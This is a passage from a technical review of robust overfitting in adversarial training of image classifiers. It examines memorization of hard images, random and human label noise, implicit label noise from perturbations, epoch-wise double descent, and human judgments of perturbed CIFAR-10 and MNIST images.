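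The FGSM result is weaker evidence because Liu and colleagues tested those networks against FGSM itself, and they note that FGSM training doesn't make a network truly robust. Rice and colleagues did find robust overfitting when they reduced the FGSM step size to avoid catastrophic overfitting, so training with a single-step attack doesn't prevent the decline if the training works properly.

### Holding hard images out of training

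Lee and colleagues tested for memorization directly by training one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on all but the 5,000 hardest, then testing both on those 5,000. Robust accuracy was as high as 100% for the network trained on them and about 0% for the other. On the 5,000 easiest images, accuracy remained substantial even when the network hadn't been trained on them.

This looks like a memorization score close to 1 under attack. But Feldman's score is based on removing one image at a time, while this test removes 5,000 at once, including images that might have helped the network classify other removed images. If the training set contains three similar, hard photographs of ostriches, the test removes all of them, and the network may fail on each even though it could have learned to classify it from the other two.

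The way Lee and colleagues selected the images almost guarantees a score near 0%. They picked the 5,000 that networks misclassify most often *while training on them*, and different networks mostly agree on which images are hard. A network that has never seen these images should therefore do at least as badly. The selection doesn't guarantee the other result, that the network fits nearly all of these images when it trains on them.

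Lee and colleagues go further and argue that hard images contain no robust features, meaning patterns that still indicate the class after an attack. They reason that if hard images had such features, a network trained on the other 45,000 images could recognize some of the hard ones. Because a network can still fit the hard images, they conclude that these images must contain a "memorization feature", which works like a robust feature on the training image but not on new ones. The first step of this argument is doubtful. An ostrich's long neck might survive an attack, but a network can't learn to use it from 45,000 images that show no other ostriches.

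Memorization under attack also extends beyond the hardest images. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT on CIFAR-100 and reached 85% robust accuracy on the training set but only 22% on the test set. If Feldman's identity carries over to robust accuracy, the average memorization score under attack is roughly 0.63. The hardest tenth of the images could contribute at most 0.10 of that, even if each scored 1, so most of the memorization must come from the other images.

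Xu and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't select images by whether they fail under attack. They called a CIFAR-100 training image atypical if its memorization score in *standard* training was above 0.15, as it was for about 40% of the training set. They then found the test images that depend on these atypical images, meaning that a standard network is much less likely to classify the test image correctly if the training image is deleted.

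During adversarial training, the ResNet-18's robust accuracy on the atypical training images reached about 80%. Clean accuracy on the matching test images rose gradually to nearly 40%, but robust accuracy on them stayed around 10% throughout. Memorizing atypical training images thus seems to help the network recognize similar test images, as Feldman's argument predicts, but only when those test images are not attacked. Xu and colleagues suggest that rare kinds of images have too few examples for the network to learn robustness, which requires more data than clean accuracy does.

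Robust accuracy on these test images stayed flat at 10%, so the late drop on CIFAR-100 must come from other test images, which the network could classify correctly under attack earlier in training. A full explanation has to connect fitting unusual training images to errors on more ordinary test images.

Training on hard images alone can't establish that fitting them makes robust accuracy fall, because the training set then contains almost no ordinary examples. Xu and colleagues came closer by training on the typical CIFAR-100 images (those with memorization scores below 0.02) plus none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. At the end of training, a ResNet-18 trained without atypical images had 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. With all of them it had 44%, despite having far more training data, and its clean accuracy on typical images fell from 92% to 85%. Adding atypical images did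 no such harm under standard training. Because these figures are from the last epochs, they can't be used to determine whether the atypical images deepened the late decline or lowered robust accuracy throughout.

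## What do wrong labels do to adversarial training?

If experimenters mislabel some training images, they know exactly which images a network has to memorize and don't need to infer it from the training loss. These labels are wrong in the dataset itself. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a different problem, where a correct label stops fitting an image once an attack perturbs it. Most of the experiments use far more wrong labels than the 0.5% to 0.8% that audits found in CIFAR-10, so a large effect in them may be negligible on the original dataset.

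### Fitting random labels under attack

Dong and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained a WideResNet on them with PGD-AT and with TRADES, at $\epsilon = 8/255$. With true labels, both methods reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set. With random labels, TRADES still reached 99.55%, but PGD-AT failed to converge. The TRADES network did not generalize, and its robust test accuracy was 0.15%. The same difference between the methods appeared on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures, and under an ℓ2 budget, although TRADES fell somewhat short of 100% on SVHN.

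The TRADES result means that the network has enough capacity to memorize arbitrary labels under attack, so something other than capacity must stop PGD-AT from fitting them. PGD-AT still failed to converge with larger networks, other optimizers, other learning rates or a single-step attack. It did fit the random labels with a much smaller perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 1/255$, but not at 2/255 or above.

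Common forms of regularization make this kind of memorization harder. The robust training accuracy of TRADES was as follows:

| Regularization | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65% | 99.55% |
| Weight decay | 99.53% | 99.53% |
| Dropout | 99.40% | 92.23% |
| Random crops and flips | 97.03% | 86.10% |
| Weight decay and dropout | 99.20% | 81.57% |
| Random crops and flips, weight decay | 97.28% | 69.62% |

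Dong and colleagues' conclusion that regularization doesn't significantly affect the network's ability to memorize seems too strong. The combination in the last row lowered accuracy under attack by 30 points with random labels, but by only about 2 with true ones. The resulting 70% with random labels is still far above chance. Accuracy on clean training images stayed above 99% in every run, so regularization mainly hindered the fit under attack. Adversarial training normally uses crops, flips and weight decay, so ordinary runs may memorize wrong labels less readily than the unregularized run that reached 99.55%.

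### Why PGD-AT fails to converge

Dong and colleagues blame unstable gradients. Let $J(\theta)$ be the PGD-AT loss on one image, meaning the largest loss $L$ that any allowed perturbation can cause. They assume that moving the image by some distance changes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the network's parameters by at most $K$ times that distance. For any two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, they then prove that

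$$\lVert\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\rVert_2 \le \lVert\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\rVert_2 + 2\epsilon K$$

where the gradients of $L$ on the right are for the clean image. The proof is short. An attack moves the image by at most $\epsilon$, so at each setting the adversarial gradient lies within $\epsilon K$ of the clean one. The two deviations can point in opposite directions, which gives $2\epsilon K$. If an update barely changes the parameters, the clean gradient barely changes either, but the attack may now find a quite different perturbation, and the adversarial gradient can jump.

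The bound allows such jumps but doesn't prove that they happen. It also doesn't depend on whether the labels are right, but PGD-AT converges on true labels. Nor does the bound show a difference between PGD-AT and TRADES, because Dong and colleagues derive a similar bound for TRADES with a different constant and can't say which constant is larger.

Their measurements are better evidence. When they moved an untrained network's parameters slightly in a random direction, the PGD-AT gradient changed abruptly, while the TRADES gradient changed about as smoothly as the gradient of the clean loss. The PGD-AT gradients for the same images were also less similar from one epoch to the next.

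TRADES seems to avoid the problem by first memorizing the labels of the clean images and only then learning to give their perturbed versions the same labels. Early in training, the gradient of its clean-image term is much larger than that of its robustness term. In the first 25 epochs on random labels, clean training accuracy began to rise while robust training accuracy did not.

Dong and colleagues tested this explanation by giving PGD-AT a similar start. They replaced its loss with

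$$(1-\gamma)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \gamma \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

and gradually raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. Training on random labels then converged. Since the loss at $\gamma=1$ is just the PGD-AT loss, networks that fit random labels under PGD-AT do exist, and ordinary training fails to find them.

With true labels, images of the same class push the parameters in similar directions, which probably outweighs the instability. Random labels remove this shared signal. PGD-AT also failed to converge when 80% of the labels were noisy, even though the remaining labels still carried information. At that noise rate, Dong and colleagues compared 100 correctly labeled images with 100 mislabeled ones and found that the two groups had gradients of almost the same size. In standard training, the correctly labeled images had larger gradients early on, which let the network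 start learning the classes.

A wrong label also misdirects the attack. If a truck is labeled "ship", PGD raises the loss for "ship", which makes the image look even less like a ship and often more like a truck. The network is then trained to classify that image as a ship. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, argues on these grounds that wrong labels do more damage in adversarial training than in standard training and can prevent convergence. Its argument depends partly on how its method selects frames from a video, so it may apply less strongly to image classifiers.

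At lower noise rates, training does converge, and Dong and colleagues found that the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels. Some of this growth occurs because fitting a wrong label raises training accuracy but can't raise accuracy on a test set with correct labels. The training curves are more informative about robust overfitting. Test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the noisy training set, so the network learned general patterns first and wrong labels later. However, test accuracy also declines late in training without added label noise.

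### Do fitted wrong labels make a network easier to attack?

In standard training, they can. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that a classifier may have excellent clean accuracy and still be easy to attack because it fits a few wrong labels. Suppose that $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ together contain at least a share $c_1$ of all data, that each contains at least $c_2/k$, and that all the images in a ball belong to one class. Someone flips each training label with probability $\eta$. If the number of training images $m$ satisfies

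$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta c_2}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any classifier that fits every training label has an error of at least $c_1$ under attacks of size $2\rho$.

With this many images, every ball probably contains at least one mislabeled image. Any other image in the ball is at most $2\rho$ away from it, so an attacker can change that image into the mislabeled one and get the wrong answer. For example, if 100 equally likely balls hold all the data and 1% of labels are wrong, about 76,000 training images are enough to make every test image attackable, with 95% probability. The classifier could still be right on nearly every unperturbed image.

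Sanyal and colleagues studied wrong labels in a toy problem built from one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They generated 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to the two originals, flipped some of the labels, and trained a small network until it fitted all of them, including the wrong ones. At one level of pixel noise, clean test error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates, while error under attack rose considerably. In the network's internal representation, most of the successfully attacked images were close to mislabeled training images. Early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, far fewer attacks succeeded. This order of events matches the memorization hypothesis, but the experiment used standard rather than adversarial training, on a very simple task.

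Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the assumption about balls that contain a single class. They choose any bounded region that contains a share $p$ of the data, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. Once

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{p\,\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

every classifier that fits all the training labels has an error of at least $p/4$ under attacks of size $\rho$, again with probability at least $1-\delta$.

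This result covers any data distribution, but it requires an impractically large number of images because $N$ can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and images have many. For handwritten digits and a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal put the requirement at roughly $10^{784}$ images, yet experiments show the harm with 50,000. They also prove that no general theorem can reduce this requirement much. For data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit an exponentially large noisy training set and remain robust, because it gives the wrong answer only in tiny regions around the mislabeled points.

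The harm in real networks must therefore depend on how they generalize from a wrong label. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that a network spreads the wrong answer over a wider area than it needs to. Under adversarial training, a network can't confine the wrong answer to a tiny region. To fit a wrong label robustly, it has to give the wrong answer for every perturbation within the budget, so a fitted wrong label could do more harm than in standard training.

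The kind of labeling error also matters. Paleka and Sanyal trained standard ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10N's majority-vote human labels, about 9% of which differ from the original labels. The resulting network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while one trained with uniformly random errors at the same rate was clearly less robust. On CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the majority-vote labels were wrong, human errors again did less harm than random ones.

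Human labeling errors likely do less damage than random ones because people tend to mislabel unusual images. The images that the workers mislabeled had higher memorization scores than average, and a wrong label on an isolated image affects few others. Random errors also fall on typical images, which have many neighbors. If the same holds under adversarial training, the few wrong labels in CIFAR-10 should do very little damage.

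Standard networks are so fragile that these experiments can use tiny attacks. For one CIFAR-10 network with 10% label noise, Paleka and Sanyal cite an error of 80% at an attack budget of 0.004, or about 1/255. Label noise could have a smaller or different effect on a network trained to withstand attacks eight times as large.

Memorizing wrong labels does not always do lasting damage. Dong and colleagues trained a network on random labels with TRADES, then continued training on the true labels. With plain gradient descent, the network did worse than one that started from random weights. With momentum, weight decay, crops and flips, the two reached nearly the same test accuracy.

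### How much label noise does adversarial training leave unfitted?

Wrong labels can do harm through memorization only if the network fits them. Sanyal and colleagues reported that adversarial training avoids memorizing some label noise. They randomized 15% of the labels in MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. A standard network fitted all the randomized labels. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomized labels.

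Nearly all of the network's errors were on images with randomized labels, but it still fitted most of those images. About 9,000 images had randomized labels, and roughly 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong, since one in ten random labels is right by chance. The network fitted about 88% of the wrong labels.

Sanyal and colleagues also identified naturally mislabeled images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that networks trained with PGD-AT or TRADES had fitted none of them. This is weaker evidence because they found the images by looking through the training errors of adversarially trained networks, a search that would have missed any wrong labels the networks had fitted. The networks also failed to fit some rare but correctly labeled images, and Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the drop in clean test accuracy under adversarial training to this failure.

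*Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains why wrong labels are hard to fit in adversarial training. A mislabeled image usually has many correctly labeled neighbors. A network trained the standard way can still fit the wrong label by predicting it only in a small region around the image. In adversarial training, the perturbed versions of the neighbors cover more of the surrounding space and favor the correct label there, which smooths such regions away.

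Zhu and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and compared standard with adversarial training. By epoch 100, standard networks fitted the wrong labels in the training set as often as the correct ones. Adversarially trained networks still fitted far fewer of the mislabeled images, and their predictions near those images remained much less certain.

Wrong labels can be detected by counting how many PGD steps it takes before the network's answer differs from the given label. If a single step is enough, the label is likely to be wrong. In experiments, this count detected wrong labels as well as the loss did, or better. But the count also separates rare images from typical ones, so a low count alone doesn't show whether an image is mislabeled or just unusual.

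Zhu and colleagues saw no obvious overfitting in adversarial training, even with 40% of labels wrong, whereas the test accuracy of standard networks rose and then fell. They measured accuracy on clean images, which often stays steady while robust accuracy falls, so their result is consistent with the usual late decline in robust accuracy.

These experiments suggest that adversarial training slows the memorization of wrong labels but does not prevent it, and that how much the model still memorizes depends on the dataset, the regularization and the length of training. The delay fits the memorization hypothesis fairly well, because much of the fitting then happens late in training, when robust accuracy declines.

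Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Nrat* that adversarial training typically performs worse as the share of wrong labels in the dataset rises. Alayrac and colleagues (2019) found that label noise lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but clean accuracy more.

### Labels that change every epoch

Adding wrong labels can also reduce robust overfitting if they change throughout training. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and flipped a new random share of the labels in every batch. PGD-AT uses the label once to find the perturbation and again to update the network, so the paper tested flipped labels in each use separately.

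Using the flipped labels only for the attack raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. An attack against a wrong label often pushes the image deeper into its true class, as with the truck labeled "ship". The attacked image is then about as easy to classify as a clean one, so the network, which still learned from the correct label, got less training against real attacks.

Flipping labels only for the update had the opposite effect. Robust accuracy at the end of training rose as they flipped more labels, up to 30%. Flipping the labels for both uses gave similar results. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, which matters because flipping labels between easily confused classes made the network look much more robust to another common attack than it really was.

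With fixed noise, a truck labeled "ship" has that label in every epoch, and the network can drive its loss to zero by memorizing it. With changing noise, no single wrong label persists. Suppose each label has a probability $\eta$ of being flipped, evenly among the other $C-1$ classes. The average loss on a perturbed image $x'$ is then

$$(1-\eta)\,L(\theta,x',y) + \frac{\eta}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq y} L(\theta,x',c)$$

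The network minimizes this loss by giving probability $1-\eta$ to the correct class and $\eta/(C-1)$ to each of the others. With ten classes and $\eta=0.3$, these probabilities are 70% and 3.3%. Over the 120 epochs of these experiments, the truck would have the label "truck" about 84 times and "ship" about 4 times. Changing noise therefore works much like a soft label, and penalizes the network for being fully confident about any training image. Zhang and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the network in effect averages over many networks trained on different sets of labels.

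The full NoiLIn method flips labels for both the attack and the update, and raises the flip rate whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls. The NoiLIn paper reports that adversarial training needs flip rates of 40% or more, compared with 20% or less for a similar technique in standard training. Flipping that many labels early can make training collapse, which is one reason to raise the rate gradually.

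NoiLIn supports the view that fitting the training labels too confidently harms robustness. It provides little evidence about which images cause the harm, because it flips the labels of easy and hard images alike.

### Wrong labels on easy and hard images

Lee and colleagues varied which images had wrong labels. They gave random labels to either the 5,000 easiest or the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, kept those labels fixed, and ran adversarial training from the start. With random labels on the easy images, robust test accuracy fell steadily during training. With random labels on the hard images, it stayed close to that of a network trained on the original labels. The final accuracies for the hard images, with robustness measured by Adaptive Auto Attack, were:

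| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | PGD-AT, clean | PGD-AT, robust | TRADES, clean | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 86.82% | 46.07% | 84.83% | 46.69% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% | 82.11% | 46.15% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% | 84.71% | 48.78% |

The difference between easy and hard images is consistent with the theory for standard networks. Easy images look much alike, so a wrong label on one conflicts with many neighbors and affects similar test images. Hard images tend to be more isolated. Some of the harm from mislabeling easy images may also come from having 5,000 fewer useful examples.

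The hard images are a problem for any explanation that relies on wrong labels in the dataset. If the audits of CIFAR-10 are right, at most about 400 of the 5,000 hard images were originally mislabeled. After Lee and colleagues randomized the labels, about 4,500 were mislabeled. This more than tenfold increase lowered the robust accuracy of PGD-AT by only 0.4 points, while removing the same images raised it by 2.7 points. The network does not seem to have ignored the randomized images, since it should then have done about as well as the network trained without them.

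When Lee and colleagues randomized the labels of the hard images, clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points, but robust accuracy barely changed. Training on the hardest images seems to reduce robustness about equally whether their labels are right or wrong, so correcting the few real label errors in CIFAR-10 would probably do little to stop robust overfitting.

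## Can an adversarial perturbation make a correct label wrong?

Annotators mislabeled too few CIFAR-10 images to explain much of the robust overfitting there, but attacks might create more wrong labels during training. Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of the clean original. If the attack makes a horse look partly like a dog, the label "horse" fits the new image less well, even though the annotator labeled the original correctly. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang called this mismatch implicit label noise and argued that it explains robust overfitting.

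### From shifted probabilities to noisy labels

In this argument, each image has a true probability for every class instead of a single true label. The probabilities for an image $x$, written $P(Y\mid x)$, are roughly the shares of careful annotators who would choose each class. A blurred photo of an animal might have a 70% probability for cat and 30% for dog. Dong, Liu and Shang assume that the clean dataset contains no labeling errors, so each label is in effect a random draw from its image's true probabilities.

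An attack turns $x$ into $x'$, which has true probabilities $P(Y'\mid x')$, but the label stays the same. The total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV} = \max_{J}\,|P(J)-Q(J)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}|P(j)-Q(j)|$$

Here $J$ ranges over all sets of classes and $j$ over single classes. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no class has positive probability under both. Two labels drawn from distributions at distance $t$ differ with probability at least $t$, even if the draws are dependent. The expected share of wrong labels is therefore at least the average distance between the clean and the perturbed probabilities.

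The proof must then show that an attack makes this distance positive. Suppose the attacker knows the true probabilities and takes one step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the label's probability fastest. The drop is roughly $\epsilon$ times the slope at $x$, so the proof needs a minimum slope.

A lower bound on the slope at $x$ comes from comparing $x$ with $x^*$, the nearest image for which the label's true probability is 1. A probability can't exceed 1, so the slope at $x^*$ is zero. Let $p$ be the label's true probability at $x$. If this probability changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, $x$ is at least $(1-p)/G$ away from $x^*$. If the slope also changes by at least $c_{\min}$ per unit of distance, the slope at $x$ is at least $c_{\min}(1-p)/G$.

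Averaging over $n$ training images gives the main theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of wrong labels $p_e$ in the perturbed training set satisfies

$$p_e \ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{c_{\min}}{G}\ -\ \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,c_{\max}\ -\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Dong, Liu and Shang call $q$ data quality. It is the average true probability of the assigned labels on clean images, and equals 1 if every clean image is unambiguous. The second term accounts for the slope flattening as the attack moves away from $x$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest curvature within the budget. The last term accounts for chance variation in a finite dataset, and is about 0.006 for 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$.

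When $\epsilon$ is small, the lower bound on label noise grows with $\epsilon$ and with the ambiguity of the clean images. The squared term makes the bound fall at large $\epsilon$, although the noise itself may keep growing.

### A shift of ten percent

Dong, Liu and Shang illustrate the idea with many copies of one unambiguous image. An attack lowers the true probability of the label from 1 to $1-\eta$ and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. With $\eta=0.1$ and ten classes, the label keeps 90% and each of the other nine classes gets about 1.1%. The total variation distance is

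$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.1 + 9\times\tfrac{0.1}{9}\right) = 0.1$$

If the same slight shift occurred in all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, about 5,000 would have a label that a draw from their true probabilities would not give. That is more than ten times the number of ordinary labeling errors in the dataset.

These 5,000 labels differ from annotators' mistakes, however. "Horse" is still by far the most likely class for every perturbed horse, so a network that always picks the most likely class would make no errors. All copies of the image also have the same label, so the network can fit them with a single rule and has nothing to memorize. But the labels overstate confidence by training the network toward 100% where 90% would be right.

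Labels drawn from the true probabilities would be less consistent than copied labels, with one copy in ten labeled as something else. This weakens Dong, Liu and Shang's explanation for the harm. They argue that label noise makes the trained network depend more on the particular training set, an effect that occurs when labels conflict at random. Copied labels conflict only if attacks push images of different classes toward each other, as when a perturbed horse and a perturbed dog look alike but keep different labels. Such conflicts are most likely among images that were already close to another class.

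### Gaps in the proof

The theorem doesn't cover this example. If every clean image is unambiguous, then $q=1$ and the main term is zero. The true probability is at its peak for every image, so an attacker has no slope to follow. The example assumes that the attack shifts the probabilities.

For images as clear as those in CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees little label noise. About 5% of the labels are wrong when each comes from one random annotator, so $1-q$ may be about 0.05. The ratio $c_{\min}/G$ is at most one divided by the distance from $x$ to $x^*$, because the slope at $x$ is at least $c_{\min}$ times that distance and at most $G$. The main term is therefore at most 0.025 unless $x^*$ lies within the budget. Subtracting 0.006 for chance variation leaves a guarantee of at most about 2% label noise, which the curvature penalty reduces further.

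The curvature conditions are also hard to meet. The true probability has to curve by at least $c_{\min}$ in every direction, but slightly recoloring the sky behind a horse presumably doesn't change how likely the image is to show a horse. A single flat direction like this makes $c_{\min}$ zero. For budgets that limit the change to each pixel value, the appendix also multiplies the curvature penalty by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The theorem's statement omits this factor, which is about 55 on CIFAR-10.

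In practice, the attack uses the gradient of the network's own predictions, since nobody knows the true probabilities. A second theorem covers this case by assuming that the predictions are close to the true probabilities for both the clean and the perturbed image. It subtracts an error allowance for each image, and each allowance is at least $G_\theta\epsilon$, where $G_\theta$ is the fastest rate at which the network's predictions can change. But an attack of size $\epsilon$ can't lower the predicted probability of the label by more than $G_\theta\epsilon$. The two allowances together always exceed this drop, so the second theorem never guarantees any label noise.

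The assumption behind it is doubtful too, at least late in training. *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that a PGD-AT network's calibration error (the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy) on images attacked with PGD-10 was 0.18 at the best checkpoint and 0.43 at the last. The proof concerns a network that has minimized its training loss, and the last checkpoint is closer to that than the best one is.

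Robust networks also disagree with people. Reznik (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked 60 people to choose between two classes for images designed to make robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between people and 50% for guessing. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary photographs, which aren't designed to cause disagreement.

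### Training on fixed perturbations and on random noise

Experiments support implicit label noise better than the theorems do. Dong, Liu and Shang attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an early-stopped robust ResNet-18, and saved the perturbed images with their original labels. They then trained a WideResNet on this fixed set for 1,000 epochs with standard training. The network overfitted markedly when the perturbations were relatively large, such as 16/255, but not when the images were unperturbed. This kind of overfitting therefore doesn't require an attack that keeps adapting to the network.

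As a control, they replaced the attack with Gaussian noise, which doesn't push an image toward any particular class. No overfitting occurred, even with noise as large as 80/255, which they chose to make test error comparable to that in the attack experiment. *Soften to Defend* reports the same result for Gaussian noise and random pixels, with training and test accuracy both continuing to rise after the learning rate dropped.

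The control shows that a large disturbance of the training images does not always lead to overfitting. But an attack differs from Gaussian noise in more than its effect on the true label. It adds patterns that robust networks associate with other classes, and a network trained on the perturbed images can learn to connect those patterns with the wrong label, whether or not a person would notice them. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, attributing robust overfitting to misleading features that the attack adds. Very strong Gaussian noise may also make some images ambiguous to people, and if so, implicit label noise should have caused at least a little overfitting in the control too.

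A smaller perturbation budget should mean less implicit noise, which would explain why robust overfitting is milder at small budgets. Dong, Liu and Shang saw this pattern on their 5,000-image subset, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports it for budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. In *Soften to Defend*, robust test accuracy rose overall at small budgets. But a larger budget also leaves more hard images for the network to fit late in training, which could also explain the pattern.

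The test of data quality has a similar weakness. Dong, Liu and Shang trained ten robust ResNet-18s, averaged the probability they gave each clean image's label, and kept the images with the highest averages. They used this average as an estimate of the true probability of the label. At a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255, networks trained on the kept images overfitted less. But the average also measures how easy an image is for a robust network, so the result largely repeats the finding that networks trained on easy images show little or no decline. It can't show whether the excluded images had unsuitable labels or were merely unusual.

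### Epoch-wise double descent

Robust accuracy can recover if training continues for long enough. Dong, Liu and Shang ran PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate and found that the robust test error of a large WideResNet fell, rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs, five times the length of a typical run. A medium-sized network's error only fell and then rose, while a small network's error fell throughout.

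Standard training can produce the same pattern, known as epoch-wise double descent, often when many labels are wrong. Rice and colleagues considered it separate from robust overfitting because robust test accuracy kept getting worse in their runs. Dong, Liu and Shang argue that those runs were too short, and that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent caused by implicit label noise.

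The second fall in error also occurred with two schedules that change the learning rate gradually and with other architectures, although it came later for the older VGG-11. It did not appear within 1,000 epochs when the learning rate dropped in steps, the schedule used in most studies of robust overfitting. Dong, Liu and Shang suggest that the very small learning rate late in such a run delays the second fall.

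The resemblance to training on noisy labels suggests that the labels are noisy, but double descent could have other causes. In the same runs, the large WideResNet overfitted without any drop in the learning rate, unlike the networks of Wang and colleagues, perhaps because it trained for much longer and without weight decay.

### Overconfident labels near the decision boundary

Another group, led by a different Dong, makes a more modest claim. They object to using one-hot labels to train a model to be fully confident about images near a decision boundary, but they don't argue that an attack changes what an image shows.

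The two accounts differ most on which images are affected. In the example of Dong, Liu and Shang, the attack makes the label of every image slightly wrong. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, removing the hardest tenth of the images improved robust accuracy. This fits better with a problem concentrated in hard images, because removing them would leave the noise rate unchanged if the noise were spread evenly. The main theorem is also more consistent with this, because its factor $1-p$ makes the guaranteed shift largest for images that are already ambiguous.

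Closeness to a decision boundary also depends on the network. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for CIFAR-10 training images that robust networks consistently fail to learn. For each of four architectures they trained 60 networks, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and tested each at its most robust epoch. The number of training images that all 60 networks misclassified was as follows:

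| Architecture | Images misclassified by all 60 networks | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

Lee and Chung conclude that these failures come from the smaller networks' limited capacity rather than from corrupted data. At least 3,658 of the images that every ResNet-18 misclassified were classified correctly by at least one WideResNet-34-10. If attacks had erased the class from all of these images, the larger networks shouldn't have been able to recognize them.

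The comparison has two weaknesses. The attacks were tailored to each network, so the perturbed images differed. They were also made from training images, some of which a larger network may have memorized before its robust test accuracy peaked. Still, a ResNet-18's difficulty with a perturbed image is poor evidence that the label has become wrong.

### Do people see a different class?

Whether an attack changes the true label is partly a question about human perception. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, defined the smallest perturbation that changes the class of an image $x$:

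$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the judgment of a human labeler, $y$ is the original label, and $\bot$ means that the image no longer shows any class. If the training budget is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, some allowed perturbations turn $x$ into an image of another class.

They tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits by changing each digit to resemble the nearest example of another class. Forty people judged the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With pixel values between 0 and 1, 21% of the attacks succeeded at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited the digits by hand, the success rate at 0.4 was 88%.

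Defenses for MNIST commonly use budgets such as 0.3, but that is nearly ten times as large as 8/255. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 fooled people and 32/255 could blend one class into another. They don't report label changes at 8/255. Unlike the attacks used in training, which are designed to fool the network, their attacks were designed to fool people.

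The best evidence for perturbations of size 8/255 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, then collected the 2,629 attacked test images that it misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, tried to classify them. An attacked image counted as valid if two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence.

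By this standard, 727 images (7.3% of the whole test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. The attack had added visible features of birds, deer or dogs. In the other invalid images, the object was no longer clear.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify 90.46% of all attacked test images correctly, assuming they would correctly classify every image that the network did. Their scaling laws, which predict robustness from network and training set size, also level off near 90%. But the scaling laws can't show why accuracy levels off, and the human figure comes from only three people, all members of the research team.

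The attack did not cause all of the human errors. The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the clean ones. Some of the 727 images were probably unclear before the attack.

More recent evidence is anecdotal. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two CIFAR-100 images attacked within 8/255. Choosing from a short list of classes, most people labeled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the network did. Fort reports that successful attacks on this network often affected human perception in similar ways, but gives no rate. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people on a different question,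 whether people can tell that an image has been perturbed. It used 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image, so a change of this size may be visible even when the class stays clear.

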